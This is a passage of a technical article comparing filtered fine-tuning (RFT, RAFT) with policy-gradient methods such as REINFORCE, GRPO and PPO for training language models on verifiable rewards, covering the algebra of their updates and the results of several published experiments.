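$$\nabla\log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k.$$

REINFORCE keeps only the first term, pass@1. The later terms reward the model for solving a problem at least once in many attempts, which matters most when $p$ is small.

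MaxRL changes one line of REINFORCE, dividing by the number of correct rollouts instead of the total number. With $N$ rollouts and no baseline, the expected update is exactly the first $N$ terms of the sum. More rollouts therefore bring the objective closer to $\log p$, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce noise. Like RFT, MaxRL averages over the correct rollouts within each prompt, so it amounts to filtering on fresh samples. In practice, MaxRL also subtracts a baseline, which gives failures a negative weight.

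Davis and Recht doubt that the choice of function matters much. For a single prompt, every increasing function of $p$ reaches its maximum at the same $p$. For many prompts, a flexible enough model would solve all of them under any of these objectives. They compare the choice to picking between two standard loss functions for classifiers, where the better one varies by task. They see no reason to prefer any function to plain $p$.

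Their argument concerns the end point, but real training stops well before it. Tajwar and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 maths prompts with 16 rollouts each. After 1,000 steps, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single attempts and improved pass@k over the base model in seven of eight comparisons, while GRPO lost coverage at large k. So changing how the objective weights samples can change coverage even when the verifier and the number of rollouts stay the same. Some of the damage people attribute to RL may come from the choice of objective.

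### A group of eight with two correct responses

Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. GRPO gives each success an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$ and each failure $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. The table compares the multipliers, scaled so that the update is the average over the eight rollouts.

| Method | Each success | Each failure |
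|---|---|---|
| RFT, all correct responses pooled | 1 | 0 |
| RFT, averaged within the prompt | 4 | 0 |
| REINFORCE with the group mean as baseline | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| MaxRL with its baseline | +3 | −1 |

The last three rows are multiples of each other, so for this group those methods push the model in the same direction by different amounts. Bay and Yearick prove that GRPO's update always equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average gradient of the successes and that of the failures. Both RFT rows lack the failures' average gradient. RFT still makes the six failures less probable, because raising the probability of some responses must lower that of others, but it also takes probability from correct responses that weren't sampled.

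RFT and GRPO differ more on easy prompts. If seven of eight responses are correct, RFT trains on those seven, even though the model can already solve the problem. GRPO uses all eight and puts the largest multiplier on the incorrect response, at −2.65 compared with +0.38 for each correct one.

Supervised learning can also use failures. *NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) treats the old policy as a mixture of its correct and wrong responses. If the old policy and its success rate are known, any model of the correct responses implies a model of the wrong ones. The method uses a single network for both models and trains it by maximum likelihood, fitting one model to the successes and the other to the failures. With a suitable weight on each prompt and samples always drawn from the current policy, the gradient is identical to GRPO's. The main differences between plain RFT and GRPO are therefore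 what they do with failures and how they weight prompts, since supervised learning can reproduce the rest.

### How GRPO filters prompts

In GRPO, a group of rollouts that are all correct or all wrong provides no learning signal. With eight rollouts and a success rate of $p$, the probability of such a group is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$, which is 0.8% at $p = 0.5$ and 92% at $p = 0.01$ or $0.99$. GRPO therefore filters prompts without an explicit rule, leaving mostly those the model solves only some of the time.

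On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of prompts would give no signal in groups of eight samples, and 17% in groups of 64. Llama 3.1 8B solved 7.2% of the problems in all 64 recorded attempts and 4.0% in none. The share of prompts that give no signal rises during training as the model masters more problems. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups that give no signal and keeps sampling until it has enough groups with both correct and incorrect samples. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, DAPO learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

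Unlike GRPO, RFT trains on groups in which every response is correct. REINFORCE without a baseline behaves like RFT if the developer rewards correct responses with 1 and wrong ones with 0. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 and −1 instead, so REINFORCE lowers the probability of all eight responses in an all-wrong group, with no correct response to show where that probability should go. A comparison between GRPO and REINFORCE can therefore reflect which prompts each method trains on as much as how it treats individual responses.

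### Repeated steps on old data

Sampling is expensive, so developers usually take several optimiser steps on each batch. After the first step, the samples come from a slightly older policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the baseline is no longer neutral. Its contribution to the expected update is

$$-b\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\nabla\log\pi(y)\right] = b\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi),$$

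which is zero only while the two policies are the same. A positive baseline pushes the model away from the old policy, and lowering it reduces that push. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) accordingly interprets a lower baseline as added imitation of the older policy's responses.

Training on failures is also riskier than training on successes when the data is old. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of successes has a natural stopping point, the filtered distribution, but lowering the log-probability of a fixed set of failures does not, because a log-probability can decrease without limit.

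Importance ratios correct for the data having been sampled from an older policy. They multiply each sample's contribution by $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$, so responses that have become more probable count for more. As a failure becomes less probable, its ratio shrinks and the update pushes against it less. For whole responses, the correction is exact on average but very noisy. If every token in a 1,000-token response has become 1% more probable, the ratio is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove that, for a broad class of updates on old data, the optimal policy can remain a resting point only with whole-response ratios or with a KL penalty and one particular baseline.

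PPO and GRPO use a separate ratio for each token, which is much less noisy but only approximately correct. Clipping limits the approximation error. With a 20% limit, the cap on increases mainly affects rare tokens. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the cap at 1.2%, while a token at 90% can never reach it because its probability would have to rise to 108%.

On the first step after sampling, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect, so ratios and clipping only affect training on reused data. Developers can also add them to filtering, as Xiong and colleagues did in a method they call RAFT++.

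### What PPO's value network adds

PPO's value network predicts the chance of success at each token, so PPO can distinguish good steps from bad ones within a response. Suppose a model is adding up the primes below 20. The predicted chance of success starts at 0.4, rises to 0.8 once the model has listed all eight primes correctly, and drops to 0.02 when it makes an arithmetic error. If the advantage is the change in the prediction, the list gets +0.4 and the error gets −0.78. GRPO would penalise both equally, and RFT would discard the whole response.

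A value network could in principle also credit a step that has never appeared in a successful response. Suppose a coding agent is given a test that reproduces the bug in one task, and succeeds. In another task, it writes such a test itself, but then breaks something else and fails. After training on the first task, the value network may predict a high chance of success whenever such a test exists. It would then credit the agent for writing the test, even though that response failed. Filtering cannot do this because it trains only on complete successes.

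Whether PPO credits useful steps in failed responses depends on its settings. If the advantage is the final reward minus the value network's prediction at that token, a failed response can never contain a positive advantage. PPO credits such steps only when it uses later predictions in place of part of the final reward. The network must also make similar predictions for different histories that leave the agent in similar positions, and errors in its predictions become errors in the update. With enough samples, GRPO would also reinforce the useful step without a value network, because some attempts that include the test would succeed.

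Shao and colleagues describe another way to credit individual steps. A separate reward model scores each reasoning step, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that point on. In their experiments, this variant of GRPO did better than the version that gives each response a single score.

### The argument of *RL in Name Only?*

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues argue in *RL in Name Only?* (2025) that GRPO amounts to filtered fine-tuning. In general, an RL agent moves through a series of states, and each action affects what happens next and what reward follows. In the usual setup for language models, the state is the text so far, an action adds one token, and a verifier gives one reward at the end. Samineni and colleagues conclude that the series of decisions reduces to a single choice of a complete response to a given prompt, which RL researchers call a contextual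 bandit problem.

They start from GRPO's objective, drop the KL penalty, assume that every importance ratio stays within the clipping range, and use the fact that all tokens in a response share one advantage. Separating successes from failures then gives a weighted form of fine-tuning that raises the log-probability of successes and lowers that of failures. They call this filtered iterative SFT, and in their experiments it scored about as well as GRPO.

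The algebra is sound, but the name is misleading because the resulting method still trains on failures. Getting from there to plain RFT requires the identity that raising the probability of successes and lowering the probability of failures are equivalent on average. This identity holds only if the samples are fresh and the weights don't depend on the individual response. The paper's version of GRPO breaks the second condition by dividing each response's contribution by its length. A failed response of 1,000 tokens then gets a tenth of the per-token penalty of a failed response of 100 tokens, which favours long failures.

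The simplified method gives successes and failures equal weight. If two of eight responses are correct, it assigns +1 to each correct response and −1 to each incorrect one, while GRPO assigns +1.73 and −0.58. On average, its update is the same as REINFORCE with twice the step size, so it weights prompts differently from GRPO.

Samineni and colleagues also suggest that RL may only refine abilities the model already has. The derivation doesn't support this, because it concerns only the claim about filtering, and repeated filtering can build new skills, as in the earlier example of the six-move puzzle.

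### Testing the assumptions on agents

Most RLVR on maths problems gives one reward per response, but a developer can also reward intermediate steps, such as each test that an agent's code passes. Many don't. Decugis and colleagues, for example, use one reward for a whole attempt even when they train a model on software engineering tasks.

Spreading that reward evenly over the tokens is less of a departure from RL than Samineni and colleagues suggest. When the only reward comes at the end, the reward still to come is the same at every token, and REINFORCE has always weighted every token by it. The resulting update is correct on average, but it is very noisy for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, because it reinforces or penalises every step by the same number. Step-by-step rewards and PPO's value network both let the credit differ between steps.

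For agents that use tools, the assumption most likely to fail is that the environment is deterministic. When a model writes an answer on its own, each new state is the old text plus the chosen token. An agent also receives search results, error messages and replies from users, which it cannot fully predict. Code running in a freshly reset container may behave the same way every time, but a live website or a person will not.

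When episodes include responses from an environment, REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 is still fine-tuning on successful episodes, as long as the loss covers only the tokens that the model wrote. The probability of a whole episode is the product of the model's token probabilities and the environment's response probabilities. The environment's probabilities don't depend on the model's parameters, so they don't contribute to the gradient.

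Filtering and RL no longer lead to the same policy when an action's success depends partly on chance. Suppose an agent starts by choosing equally often between two tools, one that works 60% of the time and one that works 40% of the time. Of the successful episodes, 60% used the better tool. An agent that imitates those episodes perfectly picks the better tool 60% of the time and succeeds in 52% of attempts, up from 50%. An agent trained by RL with a very small KL penalty would pick the better tool almost every time and succeed in nearly 60% of attempts.

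In a deterministic environment, one perfect round of filtering would have made every attempt succeed. Here the filter also keeps attempts where the worse tool succeeded by luck, so the agent learns to keep choosing that tool even though it can't reproduce the luck. A second round raises the better tool's share of choices to 69%, and by the tenth it reaches 98%. For agents in unpredictable environments, filtering once and filtering repeatedly therefore lead to different results even with unlimited samples and a perfect fit, and only repeated filtering approaches the result of RL.

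## Experiments that compare filtering with PPO and GRPO

Filtering and policy gradients share most of their algebra, but only experiments can show how well each trains a real model. Since 2024, several groups have compared them, using the same starting model and scorer for both. Filtering beat PPO in some of these studies, but in one it added almost nothing while GRPO added about ten points. The studies differ in sampling method, starting model, training length and how carefully each method was tuned.

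### Filtering against PPO in 2024

*Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) compares PPO with expert iteration on school-level maths problems, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Its version of expert iteration is RFT repeated in rounds, with 96 samples per question and duplicates removed. Every round restarts from the original pretrained model. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved in one attempt on GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of word problems.

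| Test and starting model | Start | Expert iteration | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, fine-tuned 7B | 41 | 48 | 44 |
| GSM8K, fine-tuned 13B | 48 | 53 | 51 |
| GSM8K, pretrained 7B | 5 | 31 | 32 |
| GSM8K, pretrained 13B | 3 | 40 | 41 |
| SVAMP, pretrained 7B | 6 | 58 | 44 |
| SVAMP, pretrained 13B | 5 | 69 | 51 |

Filtering won four of the six comparisons and lost the other two by a point. When training started from the fine-tuned models, it needed about ten times as many samples as PPO, which peaked at around 60,000 samples, but both took about a day because PPO's memory requirements slowed its sampling. In the GSM8K runs from pretrained models, cutting expert iteration to four samples per question brought its total number of samples in line with PPO's and lowered accuracy by only a few points.

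Havrilla and colleagues give two reasons for the close results. First, imitating successes is known to work well when there is no outside randomness, and writing a solution involves none. Second, they think neither method explored much beyond what the model could already write, since both converged quickly and finer-grained rewards barely helped. PPO was also hard to tune, and the model collapsed after about a hundred updates without a fairly strong KL penalty, so part of filtering's lead may come from being easier to run.

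In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison for RLHF. They trained models to summarise posts and to hold helpful, harmless conversations, then had GPT-4 judge whether each response beat a reference response. They tested PPO, plain REINFORCE, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and RAFT. RLOO samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. RAFT trains only on the best response in each group. The figures are the percentage of responses that beat the reference.

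| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RAFT, four samples | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

RAFT beat PPO on every task but never beat RLOO with the same number of samples. Averaged over the three columns, RLOO led by 2.4 points with four samples per prompt and by 5.2 with two. The PPO run on Llama seems to have failed, since the model's replies on the dialogue task averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RAFT and RLOO. The 31-point gap between RAFT and PPO there is probably due more to PPO's settings than to any strength of filtering.

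Ahmadian and colleagues also removed parts of PPO one by one. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in an average batch, and training went slightly better without it. When they added random noise to the reward, RAFT's performance fell more than RLOO's, because a method that trains only on the top-ranked response depends heavily on correct ranking. A maths verifier makes far fewer ranking errors than a noisy reward model, so this weakness should matter less in RLVR.

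### RAFT and GRPO on maths problems

Xiong and colleagues compared filtering to the standard RLVR algorithms. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on prompts from Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 problems that range from school exercises to olympiad questions. In each iteration, they sampled four responses per prompt from the current model for 1,024 prompts, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. They tuned the settings of every algorithm. The scores are average accuracy on the benchmarks Math500, Minerva Math and Olympiad Bench, with 16 responses per problem.

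| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | – |
| REINFORCE, rewards of +1 and −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

Iterative DPO trains on pairs of better and worse responses. Reinforce-Rej is REINFORCE, but it drops prompts whose four responses are all correct or all wrong.

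RAFT scored four points below GRPO on Qwen and 2.5 points below it on Llama. RAFT++, which adds importance ratios and clipping but still trains only on correct responses, recovered 3.8 of those points on Qwen and 1.7 on Llama. Most of the gap between RAFT and GRPO therefore came from how RAFT handled slightly outdated samples, and little came from ignoring incorrect responses. The remaining differences of 0.2 and 0.8 points are too small to interpret, because the table gives a single score per method with no measure of variation between training runs.

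Clipping mattered here, contrary to what Ahmadian and colleagues found. RAFT with importance ratios but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT. Xiong and colleagues suggest that clipping may rarely take effect but prevents very large updates when it does.

### Removing all-wrong and all-correct prompts

GRPO beat REINFORCE by 4.2 points on Llama. To find out why, Xiong and colleagues started from REINFORCE and changed one part at a time:

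- Removing prompts with four wrong responses raised the training reward substantially.
- Removing prompts with four correct responses did little on its own.
- Removing both kinds gave a slightly higher reward and kept entropy steadier.
- Dividing by the standard deviation as well added almost nothing.

They conclude that GRPO's main advantage is that it ignores prompts for which every sampled response is wrong. But the size of this effect depends on their version of REINFORCE, which still trains on these all-wrong groups of responses because it gives each wrong response a reward of −1 and subtracts no baseline. For a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, 66% of groups are all wrong. The ablation therefore helps explain why this form of REINFORCE trails GRPO, but it cannot explain a gap between GRPO and filtering, because filtering also ignores all-wrong groups.

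Another result is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Subtracting the mean reward for each prompt also cancels the contribution of all-wrong groups, so it should help about as much as removing them. But it did not raise the reward, and it increased the KL divergence from the starting model. This is also surprising because, with four responses per prompt, the resulting advantages are within about 15% of GRPO's, and GRPO did well. Implementation details or variation between runs may explain the discrepancy, and either would make the ablation less conclusive.

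### The early lead of positive-only training

RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed at around iteration 100, after about 410,000 sampled responses, and GRPO eventually overtook it. Entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ on both models, and the slowdown came once entropy had settled at a low level. Xiong and colleagues infer that the model had stopped producing varied solutions and so had less to learn from.

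A further experiment on Llama supports the idea that low entropy caused the slowdown, which the timing alone doesn't prove. Raising the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%, which lets the probability of rare tokens grow more in each update, made entropy more stable and improved RAFT++'s performance later in training. So changing the clipping limit can fix at least part of the weakness of positive-only training, although training on failures also helps preserve variety.

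### Filtering with and without failures

Samineni and colleagues also drew fresh samples at every step, five responses per prompt. Every method skipped prompts whose responses were all correct or all wrong. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target.

| Model and task | Start | Successes only | Successes and failures | GRPO |
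|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | near 0 | 51.7 | 55.7 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 22.7 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 78.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 35.8 | 57.3 | 63.1 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 75.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | near 0 | 44.0 | 37.9 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | near 0 | 53.6 | 65.9 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown | near 0 | 56.9 | 54.9 | 56.0 |

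Samineni and colleagues equate GRPO with training on both successes and failures, and this method scored close to GRPO in every comparison. Training only on successes scored 3 to 5 points below GRPO on GSM8K. On Countdown, it scored slightly above GRPO in two comparisons and 18 points below it in one. Training only on failures scored about as well as GRPO on GSM8K with the two Qwen models, but scored zero on Countdown.

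The paper also reports GSM8K results for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct scored 83.7 when trained on successes and failures, 82.4 with GRPO and 81.9 with PPO. Qwen3-8B scored 91.5, 92.1 and 91.8, respectively. The paper gives no successes-only results for these larger models, so we can learn little about plain filtering from these close scores.

Accuracy on MATH-500, a harder test, varied much more for the Llama models trained on GSM8K. GRPO raised the 1-billion-parameter model's score from 23.4 to 33.0, while filtering raised it only to 25.4. GRPO lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 40.8 to 34.0, while filtering raised it to 48.6. Because the better method differed between two closely related models, any single row is weak evidence.

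### A controlled test with one draw of samples

GRPO learns only from prompts with a mix of successes and failures, so its advantage over filtering might come from the prompts it selects. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) tested whether filtering catches up when it gets the same prompts. On 7 September 2026, six days before starting training, Chaudhry registered the hypotheses and the results that would refute them.

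The task is a synthetic counting puzzle. A program generates the puzzles and computes each answer. In one example, the model has to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the even ones, then keep only those divisible by 8, square them, reverse their digits and find the median, using the lower middle value if there are two. The answer is 652.

All runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters, instead of the whole model. The study used three sets of training prompts:

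- Easy: 100 puzzles that the base model solved in at least six of eight attempts.
- Mixed: 100 puzzles, split about evenly between easy, medium and hard.
- Curated: the 73 puzzles in the mixed set that the base model solved in one to seven of eight attempts.

RFT drew 192 responses per prompt from the base model once, then fine-tuned on the distinct correct ones. GRPO drew fresh responses over 300 steps. GRPO had 19,200 responses on each prompt set. RFT had the same number on the easy and mixed sets but 14,016 on the curated set. To avoid comparing GRPO with a badly tuned baseline, Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for RFT on each prompt set, 27 runs in all. GRPO used one recipe published by other researchers, with small changes and no tuning.

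The base model solved 67.3% of the 300 test puzzles with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The table gives the percentage solved after training, averaged over three runs with different random seeds.

| Training prompts | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

The 95% interval for GRPO's lead on the curated prompts was 6.7 to 15.1 points. Chaudhry had predicted that curating the prompts would recover most of GRPO's advantage, but RFT scored 2.7 points lower with the curated prompts than with the full mixed set. A model's score could change by 2.3 points when Chaudhry re-evaluated it on a different machine, so the drop is too small to show that curation hurt, though it is fair to conclude that it didn't help.

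GRPO's gains came mostly from hard puzzles. The base model solved 29% of these, the RFT models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. RFT had little chance to learn them because hard prompts supplied only 595 of its 7,961 training responses in the mixed set. Chaudhry did not cap the number of responses per prompt and acknowledges that a cap might have narrowed the gap.

Chaudhry then ran RFT on the curated prompts in three rounds, with 64 samples per prompt in each round and the last two rounds sampling from the latest model. This raised the score from 66.9% to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap to GRPO. The extra rounds also added optimiser steps and training samples, so fresher samples may not explain the whole improvement. The rest of the gap could come from GRPO training on failures, using a higher learning rate, refreshing its samples 300 times instead of three, or using more samples.

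GRPO's responses were longer than RFT's and more often reached the 4,352-token limit, in which case they were marked wrong. GRPO would still lead by at least six points on the test puzzles if every truncated RFT response were counted as correct and every truncated GRPO response as wrong. On a separate set of harder puzzles, the limit cut off 20% to 55% of GRPO's responses, too many for a firm conclusion. The study covers only one synthetic task and one 4-billion-parameter model, with three runs per method. GRPO beat this form of RFT, but the study didn't test RFT with samples refreshed at every step, which comes close to GRPO in other studies.

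### Random and format rewards

Chaudhry also ran GRPO on the mixed prompts with rewards that ignored correctness. A random reward cut greedy accuracy from 67.3% to 47.7%, and a reward for stating any final answer within the token limit cut it slightly, from 67.3% to 63.7%. With the same seed and the correctness reward, accuracy rose to 78.7%. Each control was run only once, but the differences are large enough to show that GRPO's gain depends on rewarding correct answers.

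The format reward had a very different effect on randomly sampled responses, raising their average accuracy from 42.5% to 60.3%. Single-draw RFT reached 51% to 54%, and three-round RFT reached 58.5%. Teaching the model to finish and state an answer therefore improved sampled accuracy more than any version of RFT did, and formatting alone could account for RFT's gain on this measure. GRPO reached 70% to 77%, well above the format reward's result.

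On GSM8K, formatting could explain GRPO's gain too. The base model scored 88.0% there, the format-reward model 93.2%, the GRPO models about 93% and the RFT models 91% to 92%. A researcher who tested these models only on GSM8K might conclude that filtering nearly matches GRPO, and would miss the large difference on the counting puzzles.

### Larger models and other tasks

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on maths problems with Qwen models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. RFT trailed GRPO and DAPO even when it drew new samples in every iteration. NFT, their supervised method that also learns from failed samples, matched or beat GRPO and DAPO, so they attributed most of RFT's disadvantage to discarding failures. The RAFT++ results suggest a different conclusion. NFT also gives more weight to hard prompts, so it differs from RFT in more than its use of failures.

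In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) applied filtering and then RL to a 72-billion-parameter model that fixes bugs in real code repositories. The starting model solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and often failed because it wrote badly formatted commands. They ran it ten times on each of 7,249 training tasks and fine-tuned it once on the 6,548 successful attempts, which raised its score to 20.5%. RL with DAPO then raised the score to 35.7% after the first stage and 39.0% after the second.

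RFT thus supplied about a third of the total gain, but the two methods were not compared under the same conditions. RL started from the RFT model, sampled repeatedly from the latest policy and, in the second stage, allowed longer attempts. Further rounds of filtering might have produced some of the same improvement. Still, RL improved the model substantially on a difficult agent task after one round of filtering.

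Filtering has also worked where policy gradients failed on a task that doesn't involve language. *HexIt* (2026) trains a model to cut three-dimensional solids into blocks, using 1,024 attempts and up to 1,000 optimiser steps per round. Imitating the accepted attempts improved the model, while PPO and GRPO made it worse. Every round of PPO and GRPO ended after only 20 steps, because a safeguard stopped training once the policy had moved too far. Even so, by the third round those models had lost between a third and more than half of their successes. The settings that suited imitation were probably too aggressive for PPO and GRPO, since the policy moved so far in 20 steps.

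### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from using one name for different methods. *DeepSeekMath* defines RFT as fine-tuning on correct samples from a fixed model, and treats the version that samples from the current model as a separate method, online RFT. Chaudhry's main comparison tests the fixed-model version. RAFT and the successes-only method of Samineni and colleagues are online, and both perform much closer to GRPO. Sampling from the current model doesn't guarantee that filtering will match GRPO, though, as the 18-point deficit on Countdown shows.

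The amount and variety of training data also differ. Xiong and colleagues sampled 4,096 responses in every iteration from a pool of about 860,000 problems. Chaudhry's total of 19,200 responses would cover fewer than five of those iterations, and RFT trained several times on its correct responses to at most 100 prompts, which makes it easy to overfit. A short run can, however, make online filtering look better than a long one would, because online filtering learns quickly at first and falls behind later.

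Tuning can also create or hide a gap of several points between methods. An RL run can go badly wrong, as with the PPO model that wrote 16-token replies. Filtering also has settings worth improving, as the step from RAFT to RAFT++ shows. Chaudhry's comparison, unusually, tuned only the filtering method, which makes GRPO's lead more convincing.

Task difficulty affects how much filtering and GRPO can differ. On the easy third of Chaudhry's test puzzles, the base model already scored 92%, and every RFT and GRPO model scored between 92% and 97%. The two methods differed on hard puzzles, where correct samples were rare. Studies that rely on GSM8K, which is easy for recent models, are therefore likely to find smaller differences between the methods.

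The starting model affects the final score even when the RL algorithm stays the same. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) ran the same GRPO training on OLMo-3 7B after two versions of supervised fine-tuning, and the final scores differed by up to 3.9 points. The largest difference is about the same size as the gap between RAFT and GRPO on Qwen.

Some starting models also have easy gains that any method would find. In the experiments of Samineni and colleagues, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct scored close to zero on GSM8K before training. A model already fine-tuned for maths can surely solve some school-level problems, so the verifier was probably failing to parse its answers. If a model scores 20%, learning to give answers in a format the verifier can parse might add 30 points with either method. If better reasoning then adds 2 points with filtering and 10 with GRPO, filtering appears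 to recover 32 of GRPO's 40 points, or 80%. Had the model used the right format from the start, filtering would recover 2 of 10 points, or 20%.

### How much of the gain filtering recovers

Each figure in the table is filtering's improvement over the starting model divided by RL's improvement over the same model. A figure above 100% means filtering did better.

| Study and filtering method | Test | Share of RL's gain |
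|---|---|---|
| Havrilla and colleagues, expert iteration against PPO, from pretrained models | GSM8K | 96–97% |
| | SVAMP | 137–139% |
| Xiong and colleagues, RAFT against GRPO | Three maths benchmarks | 84–88% |
| Xiong and colleagues, RAFT++ against GRPO | Three maths benchmarks | 95–99% |
| Samineni and colleagues, successes only against GRPO | GSM8K | 72–94% |
| | Countdown | 75–117% |
| Chaudhry, single-draw RFT against GRPO | Counting puzzles, greedy | none to 20% |
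| | Counting puzzles, sampled | 26–40% |
| | GSM8K, greedy | 62–74% |
| Chaudhry, three-round RFT against GRPO | Counting puzzles, greedy | 27% |

Ahmadian and colleagues give no win rates for their starting models, so a share can't be calculated from their results. The agent trained by Golubev and colleagues doesn't fit the table either, because its RL started from the model already trained on filtered samples.

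The share of GRPO's gain that filtering recovers depends on the test as well as the training method. Chaudhry's single-draw RFT models recover up to 20% of GRPO's gain in greedy accuracy on the puzzles, up to 40% in sampled accuracy on the puzzles, and up to 74% in accuracy on GSM8K. The share can also change during a single run. RAFT++ was ahead of GRPO early in training, so its share was above 100% until GRPO overtook it.

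## What failed samples and fresh samples add

Single-draw RFT could fall behind GRPO because it discards failed samples or because it draws all its samples from the starting model.

### A policy with four possible responses

Suppose a policy has four possible responses to a prompt, where A and B are correct and C and D are wrong. Its parameters are the four raw scores that it converts into probabilities. The table shows the effect of one update on one sampled response, with a step size of 1. Entropy is in nats and would be 1.39 if all four responses were equally likely.

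| Update | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) | Success rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 1.17 |
| Raise A | 55.5% | 8.3% | 27.9% | 8.3% | 63.8% | 1.10 |
| Raise B | 25.8% | 28.5% | 35.2% | 10.5% | 54.3% | 1.31 |
| Lower C | 43.6% | 11.9% | 32.6% | 11.9% | 55.5% | 1.23 |
| Lower D | 29.3% | 8.0% | 59.7% | 2.9% | 37.3% | 0.97 |

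Raising A lowers the score of every other response, including B, which is also correct. A goes from three times as likely as B to 6.7 times. Lowering C raises the other three scores in proportion to their current probabilities, by 0.3 for A and 0.1 each for B and D, even though D is incorrect. Penalizing C doesn't indicate which of the remaining responses are correct, so the model's existing preferences determine where the probability goes.

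Penalising D, a wrong answer, lowers the success rate here because C has the highest probability and its score therefore rises most. With unlimited fresh samples, training on successes and training on failures have the same average effect, so any difference in practice comes from finite batches, reused samples and the optimiser.

### Training on successes alone or failures alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) measured that difference in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition-style questions, with eight rollouts per problem. One run used only the correct rollouts and another only the wrong ones. They then drew 256 responses to each test problem.

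| Method | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC23 pass@1 | AMC23 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
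| Weighted REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

With one attempt per problem, the four basic methods score within about three points of each other on MATH, AIME 2025 and AMC23. With 256 attempts, the model trained on successes alone does worse than the starting model on all three tests, and on MATH it falls behind from four attempts onwards. The model trained on failures alone does at least as well as the starting model at every number of attempts. The MATH results are the most reliable, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and AMC23 only 40. For example, failures-only training's lead over GRPO on AIME with 256 attempts is a single problem.

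The contrast was sharper for Qwen3-4B, a model that can answer with or without long reasoning first. Zhu and colleagues trained it with reasoning switched off. Failures-only training reached 94.0 on MATH with one attempt and GRPO reached 93.9, close to the original model's 94.5 with reasoning switched on. Successes-only training, which reinforced the model's usual short answers, did not improve it at all, even though the model clearly had the ability already.

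One likely reason for the loss of coverage is that successes-only training keeps reinforcing the solutions it samples even after the model can solve a problem, which makes rarer solutions less likely. Failures-only training has nothing to penalise once all the samples are correct. GRPO also stops updating on a problem when every sample in the group is correct, which is consistent with its smaller loss of coverage at 256 attempts.

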